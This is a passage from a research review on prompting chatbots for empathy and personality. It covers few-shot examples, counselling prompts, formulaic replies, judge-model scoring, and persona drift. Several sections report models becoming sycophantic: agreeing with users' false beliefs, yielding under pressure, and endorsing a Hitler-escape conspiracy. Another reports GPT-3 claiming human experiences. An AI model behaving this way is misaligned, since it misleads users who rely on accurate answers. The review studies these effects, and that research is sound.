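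The software can only choose from the examples in its collection, so some matches are closer than others. For someone nervous about starting a new job, it found two other people nervous about new jobs. But for someone with a wasps' nest in the front yard, the closest matches were a person who had ripped their trousers while dancing and one who had found a huge stuffed bear outside.

Choosing similar examples gave only small gains over choosing them at random. With two examples, the emotion of the reply matched the label in 13.9 per cent of cases when the examples were random, 14.6 per cent when they had similar situations and 16.1 per cent when they also had the same emotion. The classifier that judged the match was right only 40 per cent of the time. The method also relied on the situation sentence and emotion label supplied with each test conversation, which a deployed chatbot would not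 get from a real user.

Adding examples at all made somewhat more difference. Lee and colleagues measured how far GPT-3's replies were from the human replies in the collection on the three scores that Ha and colleagues later used:

difference = average of (human reply's score − model reply's score)²

Giving GPT-3 two example replies instead of none reduced the difference between its replies and people's from 1.26 to 1.00 for explorations and from 0.73 to 0.65 for emotional reactions, but raised it from 0.79 to 0.85 for interpretations. GPT-3 came closer to people partly by asking fewer questions.

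GPT-3 also talked as if it were human, like the speakers in its examples. The samples came from conversations between people, and Lee and colleagues relabelled the listener as "Empathy AI", so in one prompt an AI talked about buying its kids a dog. When the next user mentioned a U2 concert, GPT-3 replied, "It was awesome! I love U2." If the prompt had told GPT-3 not to claim human experiences, the examples would have contradicted that instruction.

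### More examples, better examples or a thinking step

*Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qian, Zhang and Liu, 2023) compared several prompts on the same collection. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, an instruction to play the listener, any examples, and the conversation so far. The prompts had no examples, one random example, five random examples, or examples chosen for similarity.

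They also tried generating the reply in two stages. They first prompted the model to infer what the user might be feeling and what situation had caused it, without replying yet. They then prompted it to combine these inferences with the conversation and respond.

The table shows the results for ChatGPT. Variety is the percentage of two-word sequences that were distinct. Overlap measures how many words and word pairs the reply shares with the human-written reply. For the last column, three people judged 100 conversations and could declare a tie.

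| Prompt | Variety | Overlap | Judged more / less empathetic than plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.1 | 6.2 | – |
| One random example | 17.4 | 6.8 | – |
| Five random examples | 18.3 | 7.9 | – |
| Similar examples | 19.3 | 7.1 | 26.3% / 25.3% |
| Two stages | 16.9 | 5.0 | 59.3% / 17.3% |

Readers clearly liked two-stage generation best, although it scored worst on both automatic measures. Prompting with similar examples scored well on those measures, but readers found the replies no more empathetic than plain ChatGPT's. Word overlap is a poor measure here, since a good reply can share few words with the one a person happened to write.

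Human raters also scored ChatGPT prompted with five random examples at 4.64 out of 5 for empathy. BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot, scored 3.89, and four models built for empathetic dialogue scored between 2.83 and 3.08. But the raters did not compare ChatGPT's replies with zero, one and five examples, so the study can't show whether people notice the difference.

Two-stage generation worked even though, in the first stage, ChatGPT correctly identified which of 32 emotion labels the collection had assigned only 39 per cent of the time. Many of these labels are close in meaning, so a wrong guess can still lead to a suitable reply. The extra step may also have helped simply by making replies longer. In one published example, about a man whose crush likes someone else, the plain reply has 24 words and the two-stage reply has 48.

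### The few newer tests

These studies used models that are now several generations old, and few tests from 2025 or 2026 compare examples with instructions for writing empathetic replies. One of the few, *Leveraging Chain of Thought towards Empathetic Spoken Dialogue without Corresponding Question-Answering Data* (2025), tested prompts that had a model reason before replying to speech. The model's empathy score was 1.35 without such a prompt, 3.14 with a general instruction to reason, 3.72 with an instruction that listed the steps, and 3.43 with examples of reasoning. But the examples reduced its content score to 1.79, from 2.14 without any reasoning, because the longer prompt led to repetitive or meaningless words and made the model focus more on the text and less on the speech. A text chatbot would not have that last problem, so the result may not apply to text chatbots.

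Examples help with the related task of recognising emotions. In *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025), six examples raised Qwen2.5-14B's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections) from 0.63 to 0.70. Google's Gemini scored 0.69 with six examples and 0.77 with 600. In that task, the examples help to define the right answer for each text. Example replies to a distressed message may narrow the chatbot's range too much, because many different replies can be good. Developers using current models have to try both approaches.

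### A counselling prompt revised after psychiatrists' feedback

Developers often revise a prompt after watching people use it. Minami, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing an Empathetic Conversational Agent for Student Mental Health*, did this with a GPT-4 chatbot for university students in Japan. The first prompt, A1, had a formal, neutral tone. It told the chatbot to ask about the student's concern, confirm that it had understood and offer structured suggestions. Ten students tried this version and found it too factual and rigid.

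The revised prompt, A2, also drew on psychiatrists' feedback and made six changes:

- mix emotional remarks into factual replies
- add supportive phrasing to questions
- balance the number of questions and confirmations
- use brief self-disclosure
- check whether the student wants detailed advice
- write prose instead of bulleted lists

Eighteen other students then had three text chats of five to ten minutes each, one with A1, one with A2 and one with a trained person, without knowing which was which. They rated the person highest for emotional support, followed by A2 and then A1, and the difference between A2 and A1 was statistically significant. Thirteen students chose the person as the most empathetic partner, five chose A2 and none chose A1. Eleven chose the person as the most trustworthy, five chose A2 and two chose A1. Some students found A2 playful or too casual.

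A study in which 18 people each try both chatbots has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The significant result for empathy therefore suggests that the revision helped, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain. The evidence on trust is weaker still. Seven students picked one of the chatbots as most trustworthy, and if they had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as five to two would have occurred 45 per cent of the time. The students also chatted about a concern they had imagined for the study, which provides little evidence about how the chatbots would affect a student in real distress.

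A2 made all six changes at once, so even a larger sample would not have shown which of them worked. The transcripts contain some hints. A2 gave more encouragement tied to the student's situation than A1 did, but did not disclose significantly more about itself. That may be a good thing, because the chatbot had no basis for the sample disclosure, "I've heard similar stories from other students".

### The same warmth in three situations

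Branch and Covaci ask when an empathetic style is suitable. They gave GPT-5.2 either the relational prompt described earlier or a procedural one. The procedural prompt told it to state facts and next steps directly and to use no emotional or companionable language. Both versions answered the same three messages.

The first came from someone who hadn't slept for days, thought others would be better off without them and asked the chatbot to stay. Both replies directed the user to emergency services or a crisis line and offered to help write to someone they trusted. The relational reply added, "I can stay with you in this conversation". Branch and Covaci think that such warmth may keep a person talking and seeking help, but that the chatbot is also promising company it can't provide after the session ends. They suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by prominent directions to human help.

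In the second message, a possibly confused user said the chatbot sounded like their daughter and asked it to come over. Both versions replied that they were not the daughter and could not come. The relational version again offered to "stay here" while the user contacted someone. A user with dementia may notice the warmth but miss the correction, so Branch and Covaci lean towards the procedural style in this case.

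The third user wanted to understand why their application had been rejected. In a public-service chatbot, the kind-sounding "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" comes from the institution that made the decision. In the procedural reply, the chatbot asked for the text of the notice and listed what it would extract, including the reason, deadline and appeal options. Branch and Covaci consider this style desirable as long as it isn't dismissive.

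They argue that an empathetic style becomes risky when it implies a role the system can't fulfil. They base this on cases they composed themselves, with lightly edited replies from one model, and they did not ask any users. Their comparison also changes several things at once. The relational prompt asked the model to acknowledge feelings and also to use companionable phrases such as "we can work through this together", so the offers to stay may come from the rule about phrases alone. A developer could drop that rule and keep the acknowledgement.

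### When every reply follows the same pattern

A rule such as "acknowledge the feeling first" applies to every turn, and even without one, models write supportive replies to a formula. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, labelled the parts of each reply with ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation (telling the user that their feelings are normal) and advice. They then looked for a common order. The typical opening, in their notation, is

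X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

The letters stand for emotional expression (X), paraphrasing (P), validation (V), empowerment (E), advice (A) and information (I). A question mark means the element occurs at most once, and a plus sign means it occurs one or more times. A reply that fits the pattern might begin with "I'm sorry", restate the problem, call the reaction understandable and then offer suggestions.

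The full pattern, which continues with more reassurance and advice, matched 83 to 90 per cent of the replies from three models and 40 per cent of those written by people with a background in psychology. On a second set of posts, it matched 60 to 83 per cent of replies from newer models and 6 per cent of top-rated Reddit comments. Part of the second gap arises because the pattern doesn't include personal stories, which 68 per cent of the Reddit comments contained.

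Someone in a long conversation may notice that a chatbot's replies follow a template, which can't be seen from a single reply. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a tactic used in one turn recurred in the next. The probability was between 0.50 and 0.56 for three older models and 0.27 for people. Frequent tactics can recur by chance, and the models gave advice in 64 to 89 per cent of turns, so the researchers also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had lacked it. The models used it much less often in that case, while for people the previous turn made little difference. The more a chatbot repeated tactics, the less willing people were to use it again, although the correlation was weak (−0.29).

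A prompt can make a chatbot's empathy less formulaic but also make the chatbot agree with users more. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 29 people in South Korea answer 33 increasingly personal questions in conversation with GPT-4o. Many found its validation generic and hollow. For another 53 people, the researchers prompted the model to criticise each draft reply and rewrite it in more natural language before showing it. The tone improved, but expressions of agreement rose by 98 per cent when the model's persona matched the user's personality and by 25 per cent when it was the opposite. The prompt may explain this difference, because it limited empathy to concerns that fitted the model's persona, and nearly every concern would fit a matching persona.

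### What raters and judge models reward

Longer replies can look more caring because they suggest effort, and this may have helped two-stage generation in the study by Qian and colleagues. However, length does not fully explain the results of Gueorguieva and colleagues. Their readers gave the three models average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20 and the human writers 3.71, even though replies from GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words, the same as the human ones, and those from the other two models were considerably shorter. The readers may have liked the template itself, which would be hard to tell from liking empathy when each person sees only single replies.

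Automatic scores are easier to inflate with a stock phrase. Lee and colleagues describe a user who wrote that deepening their connection to God was the most important thing in their life. BlenderBot answered "I'm sorry to hear that" and asked what the connection was. The classifiers gave this reply the top score of 2 for emotional reactions and explorations. A person's reply, "I think that is a lovely thing", scored 0 on all three scales.

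Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Ha and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and instructed it not to reward length by itself, but it still gave far higher scores than the classifiers. On the same uninstructed replies, its average scores for interpretations were 1.75 to 1.88 out of 2, compared with 0.16 to 0.46 from the classifiers. Scores that close to the maximum left little room to show an improvement from a better prompt.

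The evidence for replacing human raters with judge models is also weaker than some researchers assume. Qian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.485 between GPT-4's judgements of empathy and those of human raters. *Enhancing Empathetic Response Generation by Augmenting LLMs with Small-scale Empathetic Models* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) cited that study as showing that GPT-4 was "highly consistent" with people, and used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

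## Whether a prompted personality changes what the model does

A developer who prompts a chatbot to sound kind usually wants the same answers in a kinder voice. Suppose a user writes, "I've got flu and feel awful. I'm taking my leftover antibiotics, that's right, isn't it?" A kind reply can still explain that antibiotics don't work against flu. But it might leave out the correction, because contradicting a sick person sounds unkind. So a prompt meant to change only the tone could also change the model's accuracy, its decisions and how readily it agrees with users. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI has already had to reverse a personality update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy.

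### Agreeable answers, unchanged choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals), then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

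| Behaviour | What the model did | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones | How much risk it took |
| Stereotyping | Matched names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | How strongly it favoured one group |
| Honesty | Answered factual questions, half of them with invented names added, and rated its confidence twice | Whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether the two ratings agreed |
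| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's side |

Personality predicts some of this behaviour in people. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. In the models, about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some large models did better. When all links were counted, significant or not, 68 per cent ran in the human direction in GPT-4o and 82 per cent in Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3 was clearly above chance.

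Those results describe default personas. The researchers also tested two prompted ones, an agreeable persona for sycophancy and a self-controlled persona for risk-taking. Their regressions used a model's score to predict whether it had received the persona prompt. For agreeableness on the questionnaire, the coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable prompt by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, measured by how often a model switched sides, the coefficient was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so the score was almost no help in predicting whether the model had the prompt.

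The gap was less consistent than those two numbers suggest. Han and colleagues worded each persona in three ways, and the coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with p-values from clearly non-significant to below 0.001. A coefficient of 0.32 means the odds rise by 38 per cent. An agreeable prompt may therefore increase sycophancy in one wording but not in another. The study also compared these personas with default ones, which are already fairly agreeable, so a disagreeable persona would have given a sharper contrast.

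### Prompts that ask for careless work

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They gave personality prompts to GPT-4.1 and several open models before standard multiple-choice tests of general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and moral judgement (ETHICS). The prompts used the graded adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues at full strength. The researchers also tested sycophancy by rejecting the model's answer to a knowledge question and recording whether it changed its answer.

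Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered scores the most. GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 all lost 20 to 40 percentage points on the safety tests, and their general knowledge scores also dropped substantially. But the prompt described the model as "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", among other things, so a model that gets questions wrong is following its instructions. It can't write in a careless tone on a multiple-choice test, so it can only play the part by choosing wrong answers.

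The results on one test, WMDP, support this reading. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone carry out, for example, a biological or chemical attack. Fitz and colleagues count lower scores on it as a loss of safety, although a model that gets those questions wrong is, if anything, less dangerous. The drop looks more like generally worse answers than a change in the model's ethics.

But carelessness can't explain all their results. Prompts for high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, with little effect on general knowledge. Being "talkative" or "bold" doesn't require giving false answers. Prompts for high neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's score on the common-sense part of ETHICS by 10.5 points but had much less effect on GPT-4.1.

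A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered scores on the same part of ETHICS by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. This result is harder to interpret, because if the adjectives for low conscientiousness simply produced bad answers, they should have hurt general knowledge here too. Perhaps the other adjectives weakened their effect, since prompts for several traits control each one less well.

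Prompt format probably explains little of the conflict between Fitz and colleagues and Han and colleagues, because both teams used a format from Serapio-García and colleagues, though Han and colleagues also used two others. The traits the prompts asked for seem to matter more. A prompt to be "careless" comes close to asking for mistakes on a knowledge test, whereas a kind person has no particular reason to change their mind about a moral dilemma. The sycophancy tasks also differed: Fitz and colleagues challenged answers to factual questions, while Han and colleagues challenged opinions. Neither team ran the other's tasks, so both results may be correct. Fitz and colleagues also used only one prompt format, and they concede that small changes in wording can move scores a lot.

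### Training models to be warm

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to be warm than to be careless. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of warmth, mainly through fine-tuning. They suspected that a warm style would lead to more errors. In the human writing that models learn from, people who are being warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. A model that opens a reply with sympathy might therefore be more likely to go on to agree with the user.

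Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 user conversations in a warmer style while preserving every fact. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. The test questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. In some versions of each question, the user also expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the chatbot, said how much was at stake, or suggested a wrong answer.

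The warm models made more errors on all four tests, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The average rise was 7.43 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed most of this problem, because the warm models scored about as well on them as before, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

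The researchers also checked whether any fine-tuning would have done the same harm. They trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a concise, emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before the training, depending on the model and the type of question. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length, their error rates still rose by 6.99 points on average.

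The article's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which seems to contradict the average of about 7. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), shows where losses of that size occurred. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy each model lost after warmth training, with the four tests pooled.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
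|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The first column averages 6.8 points, close to the researchers' regression estimate of 7.43. Losses above 10 points were common in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, but in the two Llama models they occurred only when the user was sad. The headline range therefore describes the worse cases, not a typical one. On average, sadness increased the loss, but GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

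Some of the errors were serious. When a user asked whether Hitler had died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral-Small invited the user to explore this "intriguing piece of history together" and presented the escape as well supported.

### The same warmth from a system prompt

In the same article, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a test that is more relevant to developers who only write prompts. They used a system prompt to instruct unmodified versions of Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o to talk like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and casual language. They also instructed the models to change only their communication style, but unlike the instructions for rewriting the training data, the prompt did not mention facts or accuracy.

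The prompt reduced accuracy less than fine-tuning did, and less consistently. The largest losses, 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B, occurred when users stated false beliefs. These figures presumably come from single tests, because the pooled results in the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues show smaller losses. This table shows the change in accuracy, so a minus sign means a loss.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
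|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | +4.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-32B | −4.1 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −10.3 |

The warm prompt made both Llama-70B and Qwen-32B more likely to go along with a mistaken user, even though one of them became no less accurate overall. With the prompt, Llama-70B answered plain questions better, but adding a false belief to a question lowered its accuracy by about 10 points, compared with about 6 without the prompt. In Qwen-32B, the drop grew from about 4 points to 9.

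This is the closest evidence on the question of the flu patient, but it is limited. The pooled figures cover two models from 2024 and one prompt, which is rather extreme because few companies want their chatbot to behave like a best friend.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning causes most of these declines, whatever the tone of the training replies. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on conversations from the source Ibrahim and colleagues had used. One version of the training data had warm replies, and another kept the original replies.

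Training on the original replies, with their tone unchanged, often lowered test scores as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points on TruthfulQA in both cases. A small DeepSeek model lost 27 points in mathematics after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

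This finding is compatible with the cold-style control, because the two teams trained different models by different amounts. Shi and colleagues trained only small models and used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. Ibrahim's team made cold versions of only their larger models, so nobody knows how much of the loss in Llama-8B or Mistral-Small came from training itself, which may damage small models more easily.

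The results of Shi and colleagues also suggest that warmth itself causes some of the losses. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, using two versions of the replies. One version was warm throughout, while the other varied its tone by subject (direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support). Most of the losses shrank or disappeared in both versions. The exception was MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it otherwise gives as true when a user pushes it to, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. Models trained on uniformly warm replies scored 9 to 23 points lower on MASK than before, and all three scored below their counterparts trained on varied tones. Training data that fits the task evidently preserves knowledge and mathematical ability better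 than honesty under pressure.

### How much warmth a prompt asks for

Shi and colleagues also gave the supportive-friend prompt to GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with a minimal prompt, which asked for direct, concise answers without emotional language, and with several compromises between the two. One, called "accuracy first", allowed warmth as long as it never led the model to agree with wrong claims or hedge correct answers. Each cell shows the scores for the minimal, supportive-friend and accuracy-first prompts, in that order.

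| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (%) | 91.5 / 84.6 / 88.6 | 39.0 / 64.6 / 45.3 |
| General knowledge (%) | 73.2 / 62.0 / 73.0 | 66.4 / 69.2 / 68.0 |
| Common misconceptions (%) | 82.0 / 80.9 / 85.3 | 74.3 / 57.9 / 79.9 |
| Medical exam questions (%) | 75.6 / 73.2 / 76.6 | 55.0 / 42.6 / 58.6 |
| Honesty under pressure (%) | 12.0 / 44.0 / 66.4 | 50.4 / 38.4 / 84.8 |
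| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.67 / 4.34 / 3.79 | 3.47 / 4.67 / 3.78 |

The supportive-friend prompt lowered some scores by more than 10 points, but on different tests for each model. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. Their general knowledge test accepts only exact wording, so a friendly paraphrase of the right answer can count as wrong. The large rise in Llama's mathematics score probably has little to do with warmth. The same model scored 77.1 per cent on this test when Ibrahim and colleagues had it reason step by step, so the minimal prompt's instruction to answer concisely may have kept it from working the problems out.

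Prompts for milder warmth lowered scores less. When prompted to use a polite, approachable tone and an occasional "Good question!", GPT-4o-mini lost about 2 points in mathematics and none in general knowledge or medicine. Its mathematics score fell further with each increase in warmth. Llama's mathematics score did not follow this steady pattern, but its medical score also held up with the mild prompt and fell with the intense ones.

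The accuracy-first prompt nearly always matched or beat the minimal one, and it greatly improved honesty under pressure. But it did this partly by adding less warmth than the supportive friend prompt. In GPT-4o's ratings, it raised empathy by only 0.1 points in GPT-4o-mini and 0.3 in Llama, compared with 0.7 and 1.2 for the supportive friend. Another compromise prompt told the model to save warmth for emotional topics and not to add it unnecessarily. GPT-4o-mini then scored only 3.35 for empathy on counselling questions, lower than with the minimal prompt, even though the compromise prompt allowed warmth on those topics.

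None of the prompts reduced sycophancy much. Shi and colleagues had the models choose answers to questions about politics, philosophy and language research after reading a profile of a user with a stated opinion. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 93 per cent of the time and Llama 96 per cent, which left little room for a warm prompt to raise these rates. The accuracy-first prompt lowered them to 89 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 77 per cent for Llama.

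### Accuracy and warmth in newer models

Models from 2026 respond to such instructions much more strongly. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each of 500 scenarios, another language model played a user who pressured the chatbot over five messages. In one, a user worried about a performance review wanted help to justify manipulating test data. A judge model scored sycophancy and coldness separately. A reply counted as cold if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's own decisions. A reply that acknowledged the user's worry but refused to help with the data could therefore be neither sycophantic nor cold.

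With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the scenarios that tested for it. Seven were cold in no more than 5.5 per cent of the scenarios that tested for coldness. The eighth, xAI's Grok 4.6, was cold in 26.4 per cent and had the lowest rate of sycophancy.

Prompting the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. GPT-6-Astra's rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent. But all eight also became colder, five of them by a statistically significant amount. Gemini's rate of cold conversations rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

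Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt with both aims. It kept the rules about holding a position under pressure and added instructions to recognise what the user discloses and respond with proportionate warmth. They tried it on four models:

| Model | Sycophantic with ordinary prompt | Sycophantic with prompt for both aims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
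| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

No model was cold in more than 2 of the 110 scenarios that tested for coldness. The accuracy prompt still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy, so some of the trade-off remained. The researchers also adjusted their prompt by hand using the same scoring rules they later tested it with, so it may work less well on other conversations or with another judge.

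The wording may explain why responses stayed warm under the prompt from Pulipaka and colleagues but not under the compromise prompt from Shi and colleagues. The first specifies what to acknowledge, while the second tells the model to avoid unnecessary warmth without defining when warmth is necessary. The studies also used different models, so a fair comparison would run both prompts on the same ones.

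Ibrahim and colleagues studied how warmth affects accuracy. Pulipaka and colleagues instead measured how a demand for accuracy affects warmth, so it is still unknown whether the supportive-friend prompt would make GPT-6-Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 less accurate. Researchers could test this by giving these models the prompt with and without a line about preserving facts, then asking questions in which a sad user suggests the wrong answer.

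## Whether a prompted personality lasts through a long conversation

Most of the tests so far scored single replies or short exchanges. A tutoring or support chatbot may talk with someone for an hour, and by then the system prompt is a small part of a very long text. A chatbot prompted to be brisk might give three-line answers at first and long, friendly ones half an hour later. Researchers have looked for this persona drift, and their results depend heavily on how they measure it and what the conversation is about.

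### How researchers measure drift

One method is to ask the chatbot the same question at several points in the conversation. Each time, researchers replace the user's next message with the question, score the answer, and then discard both. The real conversation continues without them, so the measurement can't influence it. The scoring can be simple. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a chatbot instructed to always reply in French what a tourist does in London, then used a program to estimate the probability that the answer was in French.

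Most personalities are harder to score than a language, so some researchers compare each answer with the chatbot's first answer to the same question. *SPASM* (2026) defines drift with vectors that represent the meaning of the answers:

drift at turn t = 1 − similarity(answer at turn t, first answer)

The similarity is the cosine measure that developers also use to choose in-context examples. Total drift over the conversation is the area under the curve of the drift values. It measures how much the answers changed, but not whether they became colder, warmer or just different in content.

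With open models, researchers can also look at the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a kind of character, then calculate how far each reply lies along that direction.

A model's questionnaire answers can stay stable even when readers would notice its persona drifting. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. On a scale from 0 to 36, self-ratings for the persona with strong symptoms were 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while scores from three judge models that read the conversation fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The persona description was still in the prompt, so a model could use it to answer the questionnaire even if the description no longer had much effect on the conversation.

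The judges may have given lower scores because the conversation moved to subjects that gave the persona less chance to show symptoms, rather than because the persona weakened. A later experiment supports this explanation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared free conversation with a script that kept asking a simulated student about lectures, group work and homework. The script reduced drift by up to 97 per cent. It may have given the student more occasions to show the symptoms, or cued the model to show them. Warmth should depend less on the subject, since almost any reply can be warm or cold.

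### Early evidence and the attention hypothesis

Li and colleagues (not the *BIG5-CHAT* team) gave two copies of the same model different system prompts and had them talk to each other. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the tested copy followed its own prompt significantly less within eight rounds and gradually began to follow its partner's prompt. A chatbot talking to a cheerful partner, for example, might become more cheerful itself.

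The researchers suspected that the model was attending less to the system prompt. When a model computes the next token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. π is the total weight on the system prompt. If attention were spread evenly, π for a 100-token prompt would fall smoothly from 0.10 in a text of 1,000 tokens to 0.025 in one of 4,000.

In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, π instead stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified geometric model, in which the chatbot's own words stay close to the prompt in the space of internal vectors, while the other speaker's words can introduce new directions.

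They acknowledge that they observed drift and falling attention together but did not show that one caused the other. As a partial test, they changed the model's computation to replace π, the share of attention on the system prompt, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. The model then followed its prompt better, but its general knowledge scores fell as the intervention became stronger. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, especially later in the conversation. These results fit the hypothesis that falling attention causes drift, but strengthening the prompt might help whatever the cause.

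### Larger models and longer conversations

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found more drift in larger models. Pairs of chatbots discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and answered 14 questionnaires after themes 12, 24 and 36. The table shows how many of 40 questionnaire scales had no statistically significant change when the models had no assigned persona.

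| Family | Smallest model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B), 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) |

The larger models invented life stories and could use them in later answers. The small models more often replied that they were AI systems, which kept their answers consistent but made them poor conversation partners.

Assigning a persona did not reliably make the models more stable. GPT-4o had 5 stable scales without a persona, 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and 6 with sensitive, empathetic ones. LLaMA 405B had 7 without a persona, 16 with the outgoing personas and 10 with the empathetic ones. All six of its emotion scales stayed stable with the empathetic personas, compared with two without a persona. Some of LLaMA's improvement may be an artefact of sample size, because Choi and colleagues ran 20 conversations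 per model without personas but only 10 for each type of persona, and a smaller sample makes a change harder to detect.

Both of these experiments had chatbots talk to each other, which adds the partner's influence as another source of change. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that models in 20-turn debates differed in how much they affected each other's style. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A human user might influence a chatbot less, or differently.

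*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using the same prepared user messages for every model. System prompts told seven newer models to play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. The models gradually lost the characters' style and knowledge and broke character more often. This happened faster when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, the maximum amount of text they can process, so the system prompt never dropped out.

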